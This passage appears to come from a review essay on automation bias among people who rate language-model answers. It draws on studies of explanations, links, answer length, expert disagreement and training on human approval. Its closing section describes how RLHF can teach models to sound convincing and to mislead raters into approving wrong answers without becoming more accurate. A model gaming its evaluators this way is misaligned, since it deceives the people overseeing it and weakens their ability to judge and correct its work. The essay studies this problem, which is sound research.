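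Published definitions of the error vary in how clearly they specify the role of contradictory evidence. In Mosier and colleagues' original wording, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, people make the error when they "inappropriately follow" an aid's directive. Following it is presumably inappropriate only if the person knew, or could have found out, something that counted against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses a stricter definition, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite already having contradictory information. Read literally, that would exclude a pilot who shuts down an engine on an aid's wrong advice without glancing at the gauges. Whether the information was available is the better test, because not looking is one of the main ways people make the error.

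Omission errors also require independent evidence, because a missing alert can cause someone to overlook a problem only if they could have noticed it some other way.

Even early automation bias research includes an example of people making judgments without a trustworthy instrument. In Skitka's scenario studies, the gauges were sometimes unreliable, so siding with the computer was not clearly wrong. Skitka therefore measured students' leanings instead of their errors.

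### A date, a summary and two research proposals

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that texts come without independent evidence, because it depends heavily on the text.

If a language model writes that a bridge was built in 1894, the rater has no separate instrument for checking the date but can look it up in a library or on the web. A rater who could have searched but accepted a wrong date has made an ordinary commission error. The source has to be independent, so a web page that copied its date from the same model would not help.

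A rater who has the source can use it to check whether a summary is accurate, but it only partly settles whether the summary is complete. Suppose the model summarises a 12-page engineering report on the bridge, and the rater has the report on screen. If the summary gives the cost of repairs as £4 million and the report gives £14 million, the rater can see the error. But if the summary leaves out the engineers' advice to close one lane, the report shows only that they gave the advice, not that a half-page summary had to include it. Most people would include the lane closure and leave out the colour of the paint, but they would disagree about many details in between.

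Finally, suppose the rater has to choose between two proposals to find out why such bridges crack. One would put sensors on 40 bridges for a year, and the other would drill samples from three. The rater can check whether anyone has already done the work and whether the budget adds up. The rest of the choice depends on what the research would find, and on how to weigh a safe, modest result against a risky, important one. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this kind of judgment in language models, describes such choices as decisions "without an obvious way to find the right answer".

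If a model recommends the sensors and the rater agrees, nobody can show that this was a commission error, even if drilling later turns out to be the better method, because the decisive evidence did not exist when the rater agreed. An experienced engineer's own opinion is independent evidence, since it does not come from the model, and an engineer who privately preferred drilling and then switched has overridden that evidence. But nobody knows how reliable the opinion was, so we cannot tell whether the switch was a mistake. The argument therefore fails for the date, partly succeeds for the summary and largely succeeds for the proposals.

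### The number of steps in a check

Even when evidence exists, using it may take a lot of work. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera proposed a measure of this work, verification complexity, in a 2017 review of research on automation bias. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023) explain it in *Bias through Verifiability* as the number of steps a person needs to check a system's output. In each step, the person acquires, transforms, interprets or uses information.

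Checking a gauge with a marked danger zone takes little more than a glance. To check the bridge's date, a rater has to find a source, work out whether the year it gives is for the opening or the start of construction, and compare that year with the one in the paragraph. If the engineering report lists the cost of repairs in three instalments, the rater has to find and add up all three before comparing the total.

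The work of checking a text depends on the number of items as well as the steps for each. A summary with 12 claims, at three steps each, takes 36 steps to check for accuracy. Checking it for completeness takes more steps, because the rater first has to read the original report and list its main points. The length of that list depends on the report, so a shorter summary does not reduce it.

Counting steps is a crude measure because one step may take a second and another may require a degree in engineering. The count also assumes that the check eventually produces an answer. A rater can work all day on the two proposals, searching for earlier work and estimating the chances of success, and still have no way to decide between them. Giving raters more time helps only if the check can produce an answer.

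Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias excludes evidence that takes unreasonable work to reach, so a deadline can change which mistakes count. An employer who gave raters a tenth of the time could reduce the number of mistakes that count as automation bias while increasing the total number of mistakes. Reporting only the mistakes that count as automation bias would therefore be misleading.

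Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if the person can verify the machine's output. They think the ability to verify depends on the system, the person and the circumstances, and is limited by whichever is weakest. They cite experiments that changed automation bias by varying each of these factors. Those experiments show that all three matter, but varying each one would also change automation bias if their effects simply added up. A limit set by the weakest factor does fit one result from Beck and colleagues, whose reviewers had the table and the rules in front of them and still missed most of the errors that violated a definition.

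Attempts to make checking easier have had mixed results. Lyell and Coiera found that the most effective measures against automation bias were those that reduced mental load, such as better interfaces. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which Lyell published with other colleagues the same year, concludes that the measures tested so far, including those aimed at verification, had little success.

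Task difficulty may also change which kind of accountability works. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a meta-analysis in which people did better on easy tasks when they were held accountable for their process, and on hard tasks when they were held accountable for the outcome. This is a problem for anyone who employs people to rate research proposals, because the task is hard and the outcome may not be known for years.

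### What counts as a miss

Measuring sensitivity and criterion requires outputs that are either right or wrong, but quality usually comes in degrees. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, along with reviewers' scores for soundness. A researcher who wants to count misses with them has to decide how low a score makes a proposal bad.

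That decision can change the result a lot. Suppose experts score 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and 5 answers get a 1, 15 get a 2, 30 get a 3 and 50 get a 4. A rater scores every answer one point higher than the experts did, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

| What counts as a bad answer | Bad according to the experts | Bad according to the rater | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
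| A score of 2 or less | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| A score of 3 or less | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| The lower-scored answer in a pair | One in each pair | The same one | 0% |

The same rater can count as careless or faultless, depending on the scoring. Asking raters to pick the better of two answers avoids the need for a cut-off, but it cannot show whether they are too generous.

Some faults also have no fixed place in the text. Suppose every sentence in the summary of the engineering report is true, but the summary opens with the money saved and mentions the cracks only in half a sentence at the end. An expert and a rater both notice this fault, but the expert marks the last sentence as misleading and the rater marks the first. The rater scores a hit if flagging the summary at all is enough, but a miss and a false alarm if a hit requires marking the same words as the expert.

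False alarms are even harder to count. A researcher can calculate a false-alarm rate for sentences or figures, which come in definite numbers, but not for misleading emphasis, because there is no definite number of places where a summary could have had it and did not.

### How far experts agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used pairwise choices to test how well language models judge AI safety research proposals. The only standard available for comparison was the opinion of experienced researchers, and the paper shows how much agreement to expect from such a standard.

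Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, these preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

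Discussion did not help in general, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which was the case in less than a fifth of the comparisons. Partners may have persuaded each other without getting closer to what other experts thought.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they took the two scores from different people, which they think slightly understates agreement. The 77% applies only to pairs that at least one expert found clear, and agreement on a typical pair is much lower.

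A commenter on the web forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which may be too little for a considered opinion. The schedule confirms the ten-minute figure, since it allowed 150 minutes for every 15 proposals. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements, but the recorded discussions suggest that others would have remained. Baig and colleagues used a language model to help sort the causes of disagreement, and the suggested remedies are not theirs.

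| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Asking the writer |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A search |
| They expected different results, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Doing the research |
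| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Agreeing on the weights beforehand |
| Other | 19% | |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from a misreading or from not knowing about earlier work, and ordinary checking could resolve those. Nearly as many depended on results that nobody had yet. When researchers weighed the same merits differently, no evidence could show that either side was wrong.

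The agreement figure also implies that some of a rater's "misses" may be errors in the labels. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that experts make mistakes independently and equally often. For two experts to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A rater who was never wrong would then disagree with the labels on about 12 of the 92 pairs, and a researcher would count all 12 as the rater's errors.

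### Questioning a model with no other source

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied questions that have right answers but that most people cannot answer unaided. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, with a probability. Then they questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They had no other source, and they knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

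People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model was right significantly more often, at 75%, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. With the average shift, someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer would end up 82% sure if it was right and 69% sure if it was wrong. People ended with the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong (38%), and to about 82% of those it got right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, people lost more correct answers by wrongly doubting it than they gained by rightly doubting it.

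Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (73%, against 69% without the arguments), but they were more accurate when the model was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. Reading both arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall, probably because it made them less willing to defer to a model that was usually right.

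A bonus had no significant effect either. Half of the participants learned they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate on 72 similar questions by imitating the way they had questioned it. Nobody earned it. Because the bonus rewarded clever questioning rather than right answers, the result adds little to what Beck and colleagues found about paying for accuracy.

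### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had done well enough on a shorter version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its explanation, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a third. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

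Participants with the suggested questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, not a significant difference. Anyone who always copied GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The suggestions may have failed because many were poor. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 labelled high priority, the figure was 55%.

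More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues emphasise this result in the 2026 conference version. The same increase appeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned $15 for each correct answer, so this time a substantial reward did not prevent it.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right.

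That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and that, if it is wrong, 20 minutes of research has a 20% chance of exposing the mistake. Someone who finds nothing should then be about 79% confident. But among people checking a wrong answer, one in five should find the mistake and lose nearly all confidence, so the group's average should fall to about 63%. In the experiment, average confidence rose, which is hard to explain by bad luck in searching.

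Misreading the evidence may not be the whole explanation, though. One participant wrote that a legal question was too hard to resolve and that the only choice was to lean towards the AI, since it was usually correct. Some people may have been cautious at first, then relied on GPT-4's record when their research failed. There were also only twelve wrong answers, and the sources on some of them may have been misleading.

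Either way, these people sought evidence and became more convinced, so this is not quite the automation bias seen in cockpits. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a similar result from an experiment by Ong and colleagues, in which clinicians judged difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI's help even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

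A lack of evidence does not seem to explain the failures. Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers, ranging from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the best two may have known more to begin with. But the scores suggest that people could find most of what they needed when they searched without a suggested answer in mind.

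Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The 75% figure doesn't depend much on this, because the researchers chose the questions to produce it and could get the same figure today with harder questions. The kind of mistake has probably changed more. A newer model is likely to contradict itself less often and to give a more plausible explanation when it is wrong, so a replication might well show more deference.

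### Where sources, tests and questions can help

One reply is that raters can obtain an instrument even if the text does not come with one, by looking for sources, running tests or cross-questioning the model.

Sources work best for claims that a document can settle, such as the bridge's date or a figure in the summary. Jain and colleagues' newer raters, who saw quotations without a verdict, became more accurate. Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests that raters may search better before they know the model's answer than after.

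Tests can do the same for computer code, because a program's behaviour does not depend on what the model claims about it, but they only cover what somebody thought to test. Recchia and colleagues cite work showing that language models often fail to prove that a subtly faulty program is wrong, even when they can write a correct one themselves. If a rater relies on a model to write the tests, a program that doesn't work may therefore pass them.

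Cross-questioning a model can expose contradictions, but it provides no strictly independent evidence, since everything the rater learns comes from the system being judged. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. Questioning therefore succeeded in at most 40 of 192 cases, or about one in five. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would not work on a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deceiving. A contradiction also shows only that something is wrong, which is more useful when there are just two possible answers than when the rater is judging an essay.

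None of these methods helps much with the two bridge proposals. A small trial could settle one disputed expectation by testing whether the sensors detect cracks at all. Another model's opinion is a poor substitute, since Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, agreed with their experts' labels only 60% of the time.

Researchers have tried other standards. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) treats the majority vote of expert raters as the right answer, so a lone dissenter is always counted as wrong. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Experts who did not know the proposals' source gave the lowest marks to those that no human paper resembled, so the comparison seems to capture some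 of what experts mean by quality. But it rewards predicting what a field will do, which is not always what the field should do, and the result comes a year too late for the rater to use.

For judgments like these, researchers could measure influence instead of error, as Skitka did when the gauges were unreliable. They could randomly assign half of the raters to be told that a model prefers the sensors and the other half that it prefers drilling. If 65% of the first group and 40% of the second chose the sensors, the recommendation would have shifted choices by 25 percentage points, whichever proposal is better. That would show how much raters defer to a machine, but not which of them were wrong to do so.

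## Fluency, length, source labels and training for approval

A cockpit warning light looks the same whether the alarm is true or false, but a chatbot's answers vary in length and tone, and some include reasons or links. A rater with nothing else to go on may judge an answer by these cues. They help if wrong answers tend to look different from right ones, but they mislead if raters respond to them regardless of accuracy. To find out which happens, researchers have to vary the cue while holding accuracy fixed.

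Suppose a customer asks a garden centre's chatbot whether lilies are safe for cats, and it wrongly replies that they are. It could say so in one sentence or ten, with or without reasons, and as a certainty or a guess. Each choice might change how well raters tell wrong answers from right ones (their sensitivity), or only how readily they object to any answer (their criterion).

### Length

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that ChatGPT had written to questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer worked through a short statement step by step and ended with yes or no. Eight were right. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning as it was. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds. Their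 statistical model gave these estimates:

| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers without overwhelming them. But they admit that they did not vary length separately from reading time. Longer answers take more time and effort to read, so the differences could come from the amount of information, the time spent on it, or tiredness.

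A bigger problem is that each answer had only one length. With seven wrong answers in three groups, each group probably had two or three. If the medium group had two, and participants caught one 80% of the time and the other 28%, that one easy error would raise the average to 54%. The statistical model accounts for differences in question difficulty, but it can't separate difficulty from length with so few answers. The confidence intervals for wrong answers also overlap, at 13% to 42% for short ones and 36% to 71% for medium ones. Researchers could test the effect of length better by writing every answer at all three lengths and showing each participant one version of each.

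The evidence that length affects confidence is somewhat better. In experiments led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. However, a rater who feels surer of an answer may still look it up before accepting it.

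A longer answer also gives the reader more chances to notice a mistake. For example, a paragraph that says lilies are safe for cats might also mention that vets treat cats for lily poisoning, a contradiction the reader would not see in a one-sentence answer.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, varied explanations and source links independently. Its 308 participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only independent evidence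 apart from what they already knew.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot test. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, whereas links made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, links raised d′ by about 0.5, while explanations raised it by about 0.2 and mainly shifted the criterion towards agreeing.

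Explanations also made the answers much longer, so *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cannot show whether people responded to the reasons or to the extra text. Participants valued reasons, or at least the appearance of them. Some wrote afterwards that they had not followed Theta's answer because it came without an explanation. Participants also rated the justification about equally highly for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7).

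The benefit of links is harder to interpret because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. They still got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real and generally accurate.

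Links also raised confidence in the final answer, including when Theta was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier and much smaller experiment on fact-checking, similarly found that people were overconfident in their wrong judgments, and more so when shown retrieved evidence than when shown only a model's explanation. Raters may therefore take a list of links as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer.

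Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population, but the figures it gave, about 213 million out of about 430 million, make that share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. The contradictions were not randomly assigned, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons, but many participants said contradictions had made them disagree.

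A rater can spot a contradiction within a text without looking anything up, which makes it the closest equivalent to a gauge that disagrees with a warning light. Yet most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted the self-contradictory answers. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, the planted errors made the conclusion conflict with the reasoning above it, and one participant noticed "a switch at the end". Participants still accepted most of the short and long answers that contained such an error. Clues inside the text evidently help, but raters often accept the answers despite them.

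### Recommendations that come with reasons

The explanation in Kim and colleagues' experiment was part of the text being judged, whereas in assisted rating it comes from the aid, and a rater could use it to decide whether the aid's advice makes sense. Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on the aid's wrong verdicts when they also saw its reasoning, but their task was fact-checking, where a search can often show whether a claim is true.

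*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving reasons on a task with fewer clear answers. In the study, 228 people, including 72 experts, screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas to improve access to health care. They decided whether each entry was good enough to go on to the next round. Screeners had no help on some entries, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail on others, and saw the recommendation with a written rationale on the rest, with the conditions assigned at random.

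Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they saw a GPT-4 recommendation, with or without a rationale, than when they saw none. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or when it recommended failing one on an objective criterion that the screener could check against the application. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Expert screeners responded much like the others.

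This makes sense if people rely on the argument when they have little else to judge by. For the same reason, the extra agreement can't simply count as commission errors, so Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with outside experts' evaluations of the entries. One of the researchers explained in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that these experts usually gave higher grades to entries that screeners with AI advice had passed, and lower grades to entries those screeners had rejected.

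The published accounts differ on whether AI recommendations with reasons were better than no help. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports, from 3,002 decisions, that screeners did better with AI recommendations, with or without reasons, than with no help. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and reasons led screeners to reject substantially more entries that the expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, adding reasons increased compliance without improving decisions.

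The researchers think the rationales replaced independent checking, but their records of mouse activity only partly fit this. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. A rationale may therefore help people who examine it closely, or people who already disagreed may have clicked more while looking for reasons to overrule the recommendation.

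Seeing a model's reasoning can also lead people to make less use of evidence they already have. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers, deciding on each candidate first alone and then after seeing a language model's recommendation. Three facts about a candidate determined the right decision, and the model had no access to one of them. Participants were told this, yet they relied less on the fact only they had when they were shown the model's reasoning. A failure to look for information cannot explain this result, because participants already had all three facts.

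Unlike some other experiments, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no significant effect of explanations on how often people overrode wrong advice. They did so 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one. The confidence interval runs from a 31% fall in the odds of overriding to a 20% rise, so a moderate harm remains possible. Across right and wrong advice together, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, although the confidence interval starts at no effect.

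SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The researchers first presented this as a "persuasion paradox". In the revised version of their paper, they kept the figures but reported that the differences among the four kinds of support were not quite significant (p = 0.055), and concluded that the best kind depends on the task. The original pattern may still be real, but a larger study is needed to test it.

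The effect of giving reasons probably depends on whether they contain something the rater can check. If a rationale cites the page of an application where a budget is missing, the screener can check that page, whereas a rationale that calls the idea "insufficiently innovative" only puts a judgment into words, without adding any evidence.

### Assertive style and fluency

A model can wrongly say "lilies are completely safe for cats" or "I think lilies are safe, but I'm not sure". Both answers contain the same error, but the second gives the rater a reason to look it up.

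*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), an early test of this cue, varied the assertiveness and complexity of model outputs and asked people to mark errors and give overall scores. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. The distortion is more troubling than the preference for anyone who uses raters to check facts, because preferring a confident style could be a matter of taste. The overall scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

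Steyvers's experiments show that wording can also help people judge the accuracy of a model's answers. People usually overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanation, a problem Steyvers described as a disconnect between "what LLMs know and what people think they know" (quoted by UC Irvine, 2025). When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

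Tone is therefore a useful cue if it varies with the model's chance of being right. A model that hedged every answer equally would only make raters more suspicious of everything, and a model that was confidently wrong would still mislead them. Earlier work that Kim and colleagues review found that only some ways of expressing uncertainty reduce misplaced reliance.

Some changes in style may matter little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two prediction tasks, one using census data and the other student data. The kind of explanation did not substantially change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The task mattered more, and confidence matched accuracy better on the census task.

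Fluency is harder to study than tone because language models now write smoothly almost all the time. Researchers would have to make the text clumsier on purpose, and raters might mistake the clumsiness for an error. In many experiments, researchers instead plant false information in fluent answers and observe who accepts it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who accepted more of the false information tended to skip the task description and paste in whole sections of the model's text. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked the model about it, and then used it anyway. Those who accepted less read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

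These habits are examples of careless use, but we can't conclude that fluency caused them, because everyone saw fluent text. People who paste without reading might do the same with a badly written answer.

### The machine or the text

In all the experiments on length, explanations and links, participants knew that an AI system had produced the answer or advice, and no comparison group believed that a person had written the same words. So when participants accepted a wrong answer, we can't tell whether they were deferring to a machine or were persuaded by a well-written paragraph.

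Researchers could separate these explanations by changing only the source label. Suppose they show 400 people the false answer about lilies, telling half that an AI system wrote it and half that an employee of the garden centre did. Both groups read the same words and can search the web. If 60% accept the answer with the AI label and 45% with the employee label, the AI label has increased acceptance by 15 percentage points, which is the kind of effect expected from automation bias.

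If the figures were reversed, raters would be trusting answers less when they were labeled as AI than when they were labeled as human, which would run against automation bias. This would not necessarily make them better judges, since they might also reject more correct answers with the AI label.

Raters can also penalize machine-written text on one measure and show automation bias on another. A rater who values human effort might give an essay a lower mark on learning that a machine wrote it, yet still accept its dates without looking them up. Researchers should therefore ask about quality and accuracy separately, and record whether raters looked anything up.

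The choice of human label also matters. Comparing an AI system with a vet would test whether people trust machines more than experts, and an anonymous customer would be a much weaker comparison. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, advice significantly changed players' choices only when it was labelled as coming from an AI, which is evidence of deference to the machine itself. But the advice was about whether to cooperate with a partner, so the result may not apply to how people read several paragraphs of prose.

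However, the translators in Riley and colleagues' study kept some planted error marks without knowing where the marks came from, so people can accept too much without having any particular attitude to machines.

The same could be true of someone who reads the answer about lilies with no label and believes it. She might have believed the same sentence in a leaflet. She still meets the literal definition of automation bias, because she relied on a machine's output instead of seeking evidence. But she doesn't know where the text came from, and she would have behaved the same way for the same reasons if a person had written it, so it is misleading to attribute her mistake to a bias towards automation.

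The distinction affects which remedies might work. If raters trust machines too much, an employer could show them examples of a model's mistakes. If raters trust any confident and orderly text, those examples might only make them suspicious of text labelled as AI-written, and they would need practice at picking out claims and checking them. Some of the cockpit moderators also depend on the rater knowing that a machine is involved. A rater can't adjust her checking to a model's reliability if she thinks she is reading an employee's work.

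Professional raters usually know that they are judging a model's output, so they could be subject to both biases when they decide whether a single answer is accurate. When they compare two answers, though, both generally come from models, so a general trust in machines favours neither and can't explain why a rater picks the longer or more assertive one. Those preferences must come from the texts, and they matter because developers train models on such comparisons.

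### Errors selected by training for approval

Training on raters' judgments can change which errors a model makes. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain an obvious error and 20% contain a subtle error. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 20% of those with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors. The developer then trains the model to produce each type of answer in proportion to how often raters approved it, and repeats the process. Real training is less direct, but it also makes approved kinds of answers more common.

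| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Answers with an obvious error | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Answers with a subtle error | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 45% | 59% | 66% |

The raters are exactly as careful as before, but they now approve two-thirds of wrong answers, up from less than half, because training removed most of the errors they could see and left most of the others.

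In this example the training is still worthwhile, because the model becomes right far more often. A rise in the share of errors that raters miss therefore does not by itself show that training has done harm. The result is worse on questions too hard for the model to get right, because training has no right answers to reinforce and can only replace obvious errors with subtle ones. If the two kinds of error were equally common at first, approval would rise from 45% to 66% while accuracy stayed at zero.

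Training can also produce more persuasive errors than any the original model made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, if raters favour assertive answers, the model that predicts their preferences learns to score such answers higher. The chatbot can then raise its score on the question about lilies by sounding surer, which may be easier than learning what is poisonous to cats. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the chatbot has no aim of deceiving people.

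In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained language models with a standard version of the method and asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, usually within three to ten minutes. One task used difficult reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, and the other used programming problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers had reference answers, so they could tell when people approved an incorrect output.

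After the training, the rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. The models had become more convincing but no better at the tasks, much like the example of the hard questions, where approval rises without any gain in accuracy.

For the reading questions, the training rewarded answers based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. A separate group of people judged the results. So what the models learned from one group's preferences may have misled another, and the models do not seem to have learned only the blind spots of particular raters.

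The short time limits may have increased the effect, because a rater with an hour could check a program or reread a passage more thoroughly. Without the approval rates for right outputs, we can't tell whether people became worse at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones or less willing to object. Training on these approvals would reward wrong answers in either case.

Later evidence supports parts of this account. Kim and colleagues think models add explanations by default probably because people prefer longer answers and developers train on those preferences. Their experiment shows that such explanations make people agree more with wrong answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had already offered preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes models more assertive. But neither study measured how many of a model's errors people missed before and after training,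 as Wen and colleagues did. That comparison would be worth repeating with current models, whose remaining errors are probably harder to see.

A gauge doesn't go through a comparable process. Its faults come from worn parts, loose wires or bad design, and a pilot who never looks at the oil pressure gauge doesn't make it more likely to fail. Some selection does occur in aviation, because mechanics repair the faults that pilots notice and report, so the remaining faults are disproportionately unnoticed ones. But a repair brings the gauge's reading closer to the true pressure, which mechanics can measure with another instrument, whereas training on approval brings a model's answers closer to what raters like. If approval is the only standard, nothing corrects the difference between what raters like and what is true.

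Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding answers that match a known solution or pass a test, because an error then gets no reward even if it fools people. This works for arithmetic and many programs. It helps less with summaries, or with an answer about lilies that omits the advice to call a vet, unless the grading standard includes that advice.

The selection of errors also affects how far we can trust experiments with planted mistakes. Beck and colleagues planted wrong figures and Zouhar and colleagues garbled words, but neither kind of error had survived repeated rounds of human approval. Raters who catch most planted errors may catch far fewer of the errors a trained model makes. To test this, researchers could have experts spend several hours checking a sample of outputs that ordinary raters approved, and count the errors those raters missed.
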